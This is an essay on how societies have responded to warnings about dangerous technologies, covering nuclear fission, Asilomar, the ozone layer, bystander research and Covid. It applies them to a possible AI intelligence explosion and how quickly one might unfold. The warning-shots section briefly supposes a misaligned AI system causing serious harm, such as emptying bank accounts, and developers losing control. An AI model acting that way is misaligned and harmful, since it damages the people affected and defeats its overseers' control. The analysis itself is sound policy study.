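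The warning was also wrong about Germany. German scientists did not come close to building a bomb, though nobody could have known that at the time. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known they would fail.

### An accurate forecast of an arms race

Some of the scientists soon worried about what would follow the war. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate controls before an arms race started. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the idea. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the government a warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) tried to predict what would happen after the world learned about the bomb.

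*The Franck Report* argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts. Buying up uranium would not protect it either, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. Without an effective international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. Franck and his colleagues therefore wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries, and offer to give it up if others accepted inspection.

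They also thought that if no agreement was possible, the United States had even more reason to keep the bomb secret, so that its rivals would start later and with less confidence that a bomb could work.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and two months after the report, and Britain followed in 1952. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959 (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The report's forecast of an arms race was unusually specific and nearly right. It was less accurate about the consequences, because the report predicted that the race would lead to a war in which nuclear weapons destroyed cities, and that has not happened.

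The Franck Report had very little chance of stopping the atomic attack on Japan. Ten days before it was finished, a committee advising the president had recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

Governments did consider the larger proposal for international control. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer drew up a plan for a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. In June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed partly to please Congress, presented a harsher version to the United Nations. It would take away the Soviet veto on nuclear matters and begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until later. The Soviet Union proposed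 instead that the United States destroy its bombs within three months. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough reasons. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to more foreign spying than he would ever have accepted. Any plan in stages also favoured whichever side had to give up less at the start.

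Many American officials did not believe the forecast. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was too primitive to catch up soon. People in wartime Washington joked that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Meanwhile, Soviet spies were sending home thousands of pages on how to build an atomic bomb, which by common estimates saved their country a year or two.

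A minister who believed the report could still have used it to argue for more bombs, because if an arms race was certain, he might want to start early and build quickly. The scientists had forecast what would happen if every country acted in its own interest, but knowing this did not change any country's interest. Ord concludes that the scientists showed real foresight and had some notable successes, while "not obviously creating good effects overall".

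A more modest form of control came in 1957 with the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement like this may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly on a dangerous technology.

### The biologists who stopped

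In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from other organisms. He might then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the biologist Robert Pollack heard about this from Berg's student and telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes from person to person. Berg consulted colleagues and decided not to put the combined DNA into bacteria.

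Two years later Herbert Boyer described a method that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists who heard him were excited, then worried, and voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. Berg chaired the committee that followed. In July 1974 its members published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could discuss them. No law required anyone to comply, but everyone did, including scientists who thought the letter was a mistake.

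About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, in February 1975. The organisers did not expect them to agree. On the last night, a law professor frightened many of them by explaining what might happen to scientists and their universities if an experiment made somebody ill. The next day they voted overwhelmingly to resume work under safety rules that became stricter as the risk increased, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. Some experiments would need sealed laboratories, and others weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

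In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines. Any laboratory that wanted NIH money had to follow them. Companies did not have to follow them but did, often more carefully than universities. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the years as scientists learned more.

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that the danger the scientists feared was close to non-existent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that at the time. The scare over accidental escapes was probably a false alarm in the usual sense, a warning of serious harm that would not have happened even without precautions. It also did little harm. Most of the postponed experiments waited about seven months, and many laboratories became safer, which they needed to do anyway because many new researchers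 were arriving with little training in how to handle microbes.

Nobody knows whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their makers believed. Grace gives an example in which dangerous organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures would prevent half of the stomach aches if that were all the organisms caused, but if a single outbreak could end civilisation, they would delay the end by only about a month.

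The organisers kept the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technology in weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, and Berg told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because they limited it to scientific questions. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky criticised them for this, and for considering only the experiments that scientists wanted to do while ignoring commercial uses. One working group did call for a treaty against military uses. In those years the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Baltimore believes that natural germs would still make better weapons than artificial ones, and that the worry about recombinant DNA probably drew attention away from natural ones.

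The people who made the rules also wanted to continue the research. Pollack has said he would probably have talked himself out of his concerns if his own work had been at stake. Several of the scientists noticed that colleagues tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were safe.

The biologists at Asilomar, which is often cited as an example of foresight, looked only a very short way ahead. Baltimore did not know of anyone who had predicted the new methods, and he recalled little discussion of dangers more than five years away. The biologists reacted quickly to experiments they could already do. Asilomar is therefore a poor model for preparing fifteen years ahead, though a somewhat better one for a field that suddenly becomes able to do something risky.

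### The ozone layer

In 1928 Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, led a team looking for a safer refrigerant. The gases then in use were poisonous or flammable, and leaks from refrigerators had killed people. The team chose chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans and to make foam.

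For more than forty years hardly anyone asked where these gases went. When the British scientist James Lovelock found them in the air over the Atlantic, he wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard". Then Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, realised that gases which react with nothing near the ground would survive long enough to drift up to the ozone layer. In June 1974 they published a warning that sunlight would break the gases apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

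Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy around 100,000 molecules of ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Molina and Rowland understood the reactions well enough to expect a loss of ozone, though they had not measured any.

Manufacturers attacked the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, but many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most aerosols. A few other countries took similar steps. Roll-on deodorants and pump sprays already existed, so giving up these aerosols took little sacrifice. Progress then stalled. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16 per cent of ozone would eventually be lost, but in 1984 it estimated only 2 to 4 per cent. Meanwhile, producers were selling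 more CFCs for other uses.

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had marked them as probable errors. No model had predicted the hole. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the cause of ozone loss, but they had not considered the most damaging reactions, which take place on ice particles in the very cold clouds over Antarctica.

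Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while researchers were still flying instruments into the ozone hole to prove that chlorine was responsible. The first version only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But it also required regular reviews, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer countries ten extra years. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they moved the date forward. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had supported international limits in 1986 because it expected to sell the replacements and wanted its competitors to face the same rules.

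Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in the 2060s. A team led by NASA's Paul Newman calculated that without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

The 1974 warning led to some bans on aerosols and eleven years of research and diplomacy, but it did not produce the treaty on its own. When the hole was discovered, scientists already had a likely cause and governments were already talking. The hole was a warning shot, a limited harm that revealed a larger danger before it arrived. Luck also helped. In his Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry could have used bromine in place of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought using it would have caused a hole over the whole world in the 1970s, probably before anyone understood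 why.

### Why two of the warnings worked better

| | Nuclear fission | Recombinant DNA | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 11 years from patent to bomb; 4 from the Franck Report to the Soviet test | Almost none: the experiments were already possible | 11 years from theory to ozone hole, and decades more to limit the damage |
| Number of actors | A few laboratories in 1939; two rival powers in 1946 | A small field, mostly with one source of funds | A small number of large producers, but many governments |
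| Cost of restraint | Scientific credit in 1939; the most powerful weapon in 1946 | A few months' delay, then extra precautions | Moderate, and lower once substitutes existed |
| Visible evidence | None in 1939; two ruined cities in 1946 | None | None until 1985, then the ozone hole |
| Outcome | Some useful secrecy; arms race | Universal pause; lasting rules; danger probably slight | Phase-out; slow recovery |

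How much each party had to give up fits the outcomes best. The biologists gave up a few months and the chemical companies gave up a product they could replace, but Stalin would have had to leave his main rival as the only country that knew how to build an atomic bomb. Three cases can't prove a rule, but the failure in 1939 fits the same pattern. Joliot refused largely because he expected to lose out if he kept silent and somebody else published. Visible evidence explains less, since the biologists stopped without any and the diplomats of 1946 failed despite having photographs of Hiroshima. Lead time doesn't explain much either, because Szilard had more of it than Berg.

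### How an intelligence explosion compares

An intelligence explosion would share some of the conditions that helped earlier warnings lead to action. Only a few companies are at the frontier of AI, just as only a few made CFCs, and the AI companies' research staff number only in the thousands. Grace wrote in 2015 that AI differed from recombinant DNA partly because AI researchers rarely led the efforts to make AI safe. That difference has shrunk. Most of the AI researchers interviewed in 2025 were worried about automating AI research, and OpenAI's chief scientist has called for slowdowns.

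The sacrifice that restraint would require in AI looks much more like that of 1946. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell something else to the same customers, whereas an AI company that stopped automating its research would have no obvious substitute for the speed it lost. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the leader's advantage over its rivals to be two months at most, so a pause as long as the biologists' could last several times longer than that lead and let rivals overtake the company. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today, even in biology.

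Zaidi and Dafoe list other ways AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology. Private companies are developing it, it is already in use across the economy, and inspectors would find it harder to check who is doing what. A more capable AI system might always be worth having, whereas extra bombs add little once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack. Companies also could not count on secrecy to protect a lead. Ord estimates that even with security like that of Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb, important ideas would leak within two months to two years. He concludes that developers of powerful AI cannot leave safety work until the end.

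The Montreal Protocol could start out weak because ozone loss was gradual, which gave governments time to tighten the treaty in 1990 and 1992. If an intelligence explosion took a year, it could be over before a similar treaty had its first review. The biologists' pause is closer to the speed needed, because it took effect as soon as the letter appeared and lasted until the scientists had agreed on rules.

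Governments could also see from a warning about fission how much they might gain from it. Neither Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs nor Berg's letter about putting cancer genes into gut bacteria gave anyone a reason to do what it warned against. But when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned the British government in 1940 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, they recommended building one as soon as possible, so that Britain could threaten to use it in return. A president who hears that a rival's AI systems may soon do years of research in a few months could easily decide to build such systems as fast as possible too.

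## Why do people fail to act on a danger they can see?

Moltke expected a ruinous war and Hayhurst thought the case against leaded petrol was sound, but neither acted on what he believed. Both had something to gain by carrying on. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people can also fail to act when a danger threatens them personally and they gain nothing by ignoring it. A long argument about whether anything could make people act on AI in time starts from their experiment.

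### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room. After a few minutes, smoke began to puff through a small vent in the wall. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror and gave the students six minutes to report the smoke. By then, the room was so smoky that it was hard to see.

Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who glanced at it, shrugged and went on writing, and only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed and rubbed their eyes but kept working. The actors might have convinced them that nothing was wrong, but another eight groups consisted of three ordinary students with no actors, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of those groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as the students who were alone, somebody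 would have done so in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98).

A common explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each student is unsure, tries to look calm while finding out what the others think, and takes their calm faces as evidence that all is well.

Later research supports the effect but shows its limits. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of people who were alone went to help, against 6 per cent of those with company. When he was large and brutal, 44 per cent of those alone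 and 40 per cent of those with company went to help.

Evidence from real streets is even more encouraging. In *Would I be helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present. Each person may still be less likely to act in a larger group. If a lone bystander would help half the time, and each of five bystanders would independently help only a fifth of the time, the victim's chance of being helped would still rise from 50% to about 67% with five (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

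Most of these studies are about helping a stranger, often in a situation that anyone could recognise. The danger from AI is much more like the smoke, because people can look at the same evidence and honestly disagree about whether there is any danger.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky used the experiment in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He could not remember ever leaving a building for a fire alarm and finding a fire, so he thought smoke coming under a door was better evidence of one. Yet people who sit through smoke will leave when an alarm rings. He concluded that an alarm mainly creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on, which lets people leave without looking foolish.

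He next claimed that no development in AI would have this effect until somebody had built artificial general intelligence. One reason he gave was that a technology can seem far away to its own inventors until they are nearly finished. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. Other people are even less able to predict the date, because it depends on what the leading team knows. He also argued that experts tend to judge the distance by how hard the work feels with this year's tools, although next year's will be better.

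Milestones don't settle the matter either, because each one has two explanations. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov showed that AI had advanced, but also that chess took less general intelligence than people had supposed. Sceptics can always choose the second explanation, and they have often been right to do so.

Yudkowsky also doubted that confident sceptics had thought hard about the subject. At a conference where well-known researchers were agreeing that general AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a high score on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. A few months later, AI performance on the pronoun test improved by a large and unexpected amount, though it stayed below the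 score the researcher had ruled out.

If no alarm is coming, people who are waiting for one will wait until it is too late. Yudkowsky suggested a way for them to check their motives. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of general AI within some number of years, and feels too uncertain to act, can imagine that everybody on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If they would no longer hesitate, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back.

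He did not think a shock would suddenly make people competent. In his view, an institution able to respond well to a late and ambiguous sign would already have started preparing. He advised anyone who meant to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best plan, and to publish it so that a weak plan would embarrass them.

### Grace's reply

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agreed that social pressure can make people too slow to respond to danger, but denied that they need one decisive signal to overcome that pressure.

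Grace first disputed his account of alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly when somebody in a high-visibility vest told them to go. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish or pay for their meals. Grace thinks alarms help in more modest ways: they wake people up, give nervous people a reason to leave that they can cite besides their own fear, carry the authority of whoever runs the building, and are unbearably loud.

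A controlled experiment supports her. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, set off a fire alarm while volunteers were matching pictures, half of them in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Of the 50 people who were alone, 26 left. When an actor beside them ignored the alarm, only 9 of 50 left, but when the actor walked out, 38 of 50 did. The contrast was sharper in the real room. Going by the published odds, 17 of 25 people there left when alone, 3 of 25 with the passive actor and 23 of 25 with the active one. Most of the volunteers in that room did not think the alarm was part of the experiment. Seeing one other person leave nearly made it socially safe to go, which the siren alone had not done.

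Grace also questioned what the original experiment shows. In earlier work by the same psychologists, students heard somebody having a seizure in another room. They were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though nobody could see what they did, so fear of looking foolish is not a complete explanation. Most of the students in the smoke said they had not thought it was a fire. They suggested steam, air-conditioning vapour and, in two cases, a truth gas to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They were right that it wasn't a fire, and an experiment without real danger can't show whether groups are too calm or people on their own are too jumpy.

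People also hide reactions other than fear. Grace thought she would find it about as hard to walk out of a silent group if she saw hundred-dollar bills falling past the window as if she were afraid. She uses a friend's word, "groupstruck", for people who are held back in this way by having others around.

In her experience, people respond to a danger by raising their concern in small steps. Somebody asks whether anyone can smell something, somebody else sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third person gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this down, and people often make the first remark as a joke so they can withdraw it. But the conversation continues, and each person who speaks makes it easier for the next person to speak. Once a worried group is large enough, its members care more about each other's approval than about outsiders' mockery.

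As evidence, she listed dangers that people had acted on without a single alarm, including climate change, recombinant DNA and the ozone layer. Recombinant DNA is her best case, since biologists paused their work before any harm was visible. The ozone layer supports her only partly, because governments agreed on a treaty only after scientists had found the hole. She thought Hiroshima came closest to an alarm, though it was unclear what the right response to it would have been. Machine-learning researchers had also become worried about AI without an alarm. She cited a survey she had helped to run, in which the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

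Grace's examples show that people can act without an alarm, but not that they act quickly enough. She wrote in a footnote that she was more worried about AI than most people, and that she suspected coordinated action on it would come too late.

She made many proposals for speeding it up, and most of them would make caution less embarrassing:

- People who are worried should say so in public, since the step from nobody to one person probably matters most. Others can help by responding to odd-sounding worries with curiosity and not laughter.
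- Organisations should write cautious rules long before an emergency. A dean who orders students to evacuate whenever the alarm rings doesn't have to look frightened on the night.
- A company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with the authority to make staff put a project down.
- Five people will admit their doubts more easily than five hundred, so discussions should start in small groups.
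- Worried people need evidence they can cite, such as a survey, and respectable reasons for caution that have nothing to do with fear.
- Anyone can announce in advance what would make them act, and so notice if they later move the threshold.

Grace's last suggestion was to build the missing alarm. Researchers would choose measurable thresholds, and the relevant authorities would agree beforehand on what to do when AI crossed each one. This answers Yudkowsky better than her doubts about sirens do. He had argued that no event would have an agreed meaning by itself, and she replied that people can agree on one. They would still have to do so while the danger was in dispute, when agreement is hardest to get.

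### Would an incident change anything?

Other people hope that a warning shot will prompt action. Early writers on AI safety often assumed there would be none, because AI would go from seeming fine to being out of control too quickly. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption is weaker now, because AI's abilities have turned out to be uneven and takeoff may be slow. A badly designed or misaligned system could cause serious harm long before any system could defeat humanity.

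Some argue that such an incident would change policy because governments rarely regulate a danger that exists only in forecasts. After an accident, they no longer have to rely on forecasts, and they might consider measures that had seemed politically impossible, such as a pause in training. *Warning shots* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Within a year the United States had set up NASA and a new military research agency, and Congress had voted large sums for science education.

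Sputnik made Americans race harder, so it is an awkward example for anyone who wants restraint. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* acknowledges that an AI incident may similarly persuade people that they need more AI, perhaps for defence. It also matters whether somebody has a suitable policy ready, since governments in a crisis tend to adopt proposals that already exist and look easy.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people take a disaster as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. A discussion on the same page describes how organisations explain warnings away through the "normalization of deviance". When something goes wrong and nothing terrible follows, the people responsible, who have reasons to carry on, decide that it was safe all along. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.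 Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets on earlier flights, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed on *Challenger*, and the seven astronauts aboard died.

Even people who take an incident seriously may not know what to fix. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers could work out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven crews that later set out to land on the Moon did so. By contrast, AI developers can often train a system to stop showing a bad behaviour, but without understanding its cause they can't be sure they have removed it.

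The obvious meaning of Sputnik for Americans was that they were behind. But if an AI system emptied thousands of bank accounts, people could blame a careless operator, weak bank security, or developers' loss of control over what they build. Only the last explanation is an argument for limits on AI research, and the other two would have richer and more experienced advocates.

### Early 2020

The first months of Covid-19 are a fair test of these ideas, because the danger was visible and experts understood epidemics far better than anyone understands AI. At the end of December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about patients with a SARS-like disease, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. On 23 January China shut down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. A week later the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its highest formal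 alarm. Yet on 19 February the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, still closed at a record high.

Then opinion changed within days. On 11 March the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force. That evening America's professional basketball league suspended its season and the actor Tom Hanks announced that he was infected. Within two weeks much of Europe and many American states had closed schools and told people to stay at home.

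Yudkowsky's theory fits the speed of the change. A basketball league has no special knowledge of viruses, but its decision showed millions of people that others now considered drastic precautions reasonable. The theory fits much less well with the official alarm of 30 January, after which most Western governments did little for another six weeks. By March, hospitals in northern Italy were also overflowing, so nobody can say how much of the change was social and how much was a response to new evidence. Grace saw concern rise and fall in waves, with enormous differences between individuals and nothing close to universal agreement at any point.

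Taiwanese officials began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and by the end of 2020 only seven people in Taiwan had died of Covid-19. After SARS hit the island hard in 2003, the government had built a command centre and written plans for the next outbreak. Britain also had a plan, but it was for influenza. An earlier outbreak helped where it had left people with the authority and instructions to act on the next one.

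Delay was also unusually harmful. When infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple if people wait a week to see what others think. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson estimated that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the deaths in Britain's first wave. Delay would be similarly harmful in an intelligence explosion if each improvement led quickly to the next.

### Motives that an alarm leaves in place

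Fear of embarrassment is partly fear for one's career. On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warned that covid-19 might severely disrupt everyday life. Share prices fell, President Donald Trump was reportedly furious, and she soon stopped appearing at public briefings. An official who closes schools for an epidemic that proves mild takes the blame alone, while one who waits along with everybody else can share the blame if it proves serious. Academics who fear being called crackpots for discussing intelligence explosions have the same incentive to wait. If the danger were common knowledge, their employers would no longer think the warning odd.

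It would do much less about financial interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. The paper still treats evidence as necessary, but wants the first rules for AI to produce it, and lists 15 goals for helping officials identify and study risks. This suggests a way to tell a sincere request for evidence from a stalling tactic. A company that sincerely wants more proof before accepting limits should be willing to let outsiders collect it.

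Rivalry may be the hardest motive to change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to deploy general AI, where the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. Each developer compares the value of leading with the value of following. The harm from a disaster counts equally in both, so it cancels out. A warning shot that makes both developers more afraid therefore gives neither a reason to slow down.

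The result is worse if each developer trusts its own system more. Suppose a company thinks its AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm, finishing first prevents 10 units on average. After a warning shot convinces the company that a disaster would do 200 units of harm, finishing first prevents 20, so the company speeds up. Its rival may be making the same calculation with the percentages reversed.

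The model assumes that someone will deploy. If both developers could reliably stop, fear of a catastrophe would affect their decisions again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore predicts that a warning shot will work only if it is bad enough to bring in new rules, such as making developers liable for harm or requiring the winner to share its gains.

### The claim after 2026

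Yudkowsky's central prediction has held so far. He imagined sceptics near the end still pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, but informed people's estimates of when general AI will arrive still differ by decades. People also still disagree about what to do, despite the public warnings of September 2026, the polls that followed, and the year's incidents with AI agents.

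He was less right about the effect of embarrassment. He expected the heads of leading research groups to dismiss the danger until the last moment, but by 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was asking for slowdowns and binding rules. That change came through years of argument, new evidence and people willing to speak early, much as Grace described. It has gone further in San Francisco's AI industry than in the US government.

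The claim could become impossible to refute, because Yudkowsky can discount almost any burst of public concern. He allowed that there might be a general panic about AI, but said that it would coincide with the real date only by luck. A fair test would need to fix beforehand what counts as evidence. The claim would be weakened if, after some advance or accident, most leading companies and their governments adopted the same costly precaution within a few weeks, and those who refused felt obliged to explain themselves. If several more such events passed and the people in charge kept worrying privately while they waited for each other to act, that would support it.

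Pollsters could look for that private worry now by asking legislators and company staff whether they favour strict limits on automated AI research, and what share of their colleagues they think would agree. If most favour limits but believe that few of their colleagues do, they are in the same position as the people in the smoke-filled room, and publishing the results might itself prompt them to act. If they already know that their colleagues agree and still hold back, the obstacle is more likely to be money or rivals.

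## Would anyone notice the start, and how long would be left to respond?

People who want to wait for clearer evidence before acting on AI assume that the evidence will arrive while they can still use it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why this assumption often fails, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, companies, laws and daily habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

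One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, which the authorities could reduce. Nobody then could have predicted congestion or sprawling suburbs confidently enough to justify limiting cars. By the time those effects were obvious, people had built towns that hardly worked without cars.

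After a technology's effects become clear, people often have some time to act before it is too late to change course, as governments did with CFCs. Faster progress shortens that time. If a technology shows its effects after twenty years and becomes indispensable after forty, people have twenty years to act. If the same history takes forty months, they have twenty months, and parliaments and courts don't speed up with the technology.

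Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, use "adaptation lag" to describe safety measures and government falling behind what AI can do. After a workshop of 20 experts, they judged that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Some defences would speed up along with the threats. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could find and repair software flaws about as fast as it helps attackers exploit them. But they point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

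### A worked illustration

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how little time late recognition could leave. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes T months, and each later doubling takes a fraction f of the time of the one before. If f is less than 1, the whole run lasts

T + Tf + Tf² + Tf³ + … = T/(1 − f)

and after k doublings the time remaining is

Tfᵏ/(1 − f)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70 per cent as long as the one before, so T = 6 and f = 0.7. The run then lasts 6/0.3 = 20 months.

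| Doublings completed | Capability (start = 1) | Months gone | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 17.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 18.8 | 1.2 |

If people recognise what is happening after four doublings, they have 4.8 months left. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, just over 39 months later. That is eight times as long as the 4.8 months and nearly twice as long as the whole run. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the original draft did not contain.

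The result depends heavily on f. If each doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the last, the run lasts five years, and 39 months remain after four doublings, almost exactly as long as the AI Act took. At 50 per cent, the run lasts one year, and only about three weeks remain after four doublings. Early on, an observer would struggle to tell different values of f apart. After an identical first doubling, the second would take 5.4 months at 90 per cent and 4.2 months at 70 per cent, a difference of about five weeks.

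### What happens if the doublings stop shrinking

If f is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months and the series of doublings has no end date. Capability quadruples every year, but the growth is steady enough to plan for. If f is more than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At 1.2, for example, the fifth doubling takes just over a year. This is Yudkowsky's fizzle, and it gives legislators more time with each doubling.

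When f is less than 1, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 20 months, which is impossible. The twentieth doubling would take about five hours, but Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can now last three months or more. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a similar series in 1985, in which computing speed first doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, and becomes infinite after four years. Ord, who retells it, proves that growth in a step-by-step process can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time each step takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks this is highly unlikely, because designing, training and testing a model will always take some time.

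A limit of this kind removes the end date, but growth can still be fast. Suppose that in the illustration no doubling can take less than a month. The limit starts to matter at the seventh doubling, and from then on capability doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold a year, until something else stops it.

Ord also warns against confusing the time for a doubling with the time for one cycle of the loop. A company might still need three months to produce each new model, while each model improves on its predecessor by more than the last one did. Outsiders would then see a few enormous jumps and have little chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems, because hardly any would exist.

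### Published estimates of speed

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort had to grow to keep it improving. Software probably improved faster, which suggests that AI systems doing this research could more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, without extra computing power.

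Tom Davidson, who worked on that analysis, and Tom Houlden later estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. These are informed guesses, since they chose their model's inputs largely by judgement.

Chan and colleagues published the most prominent estimate on 28 September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

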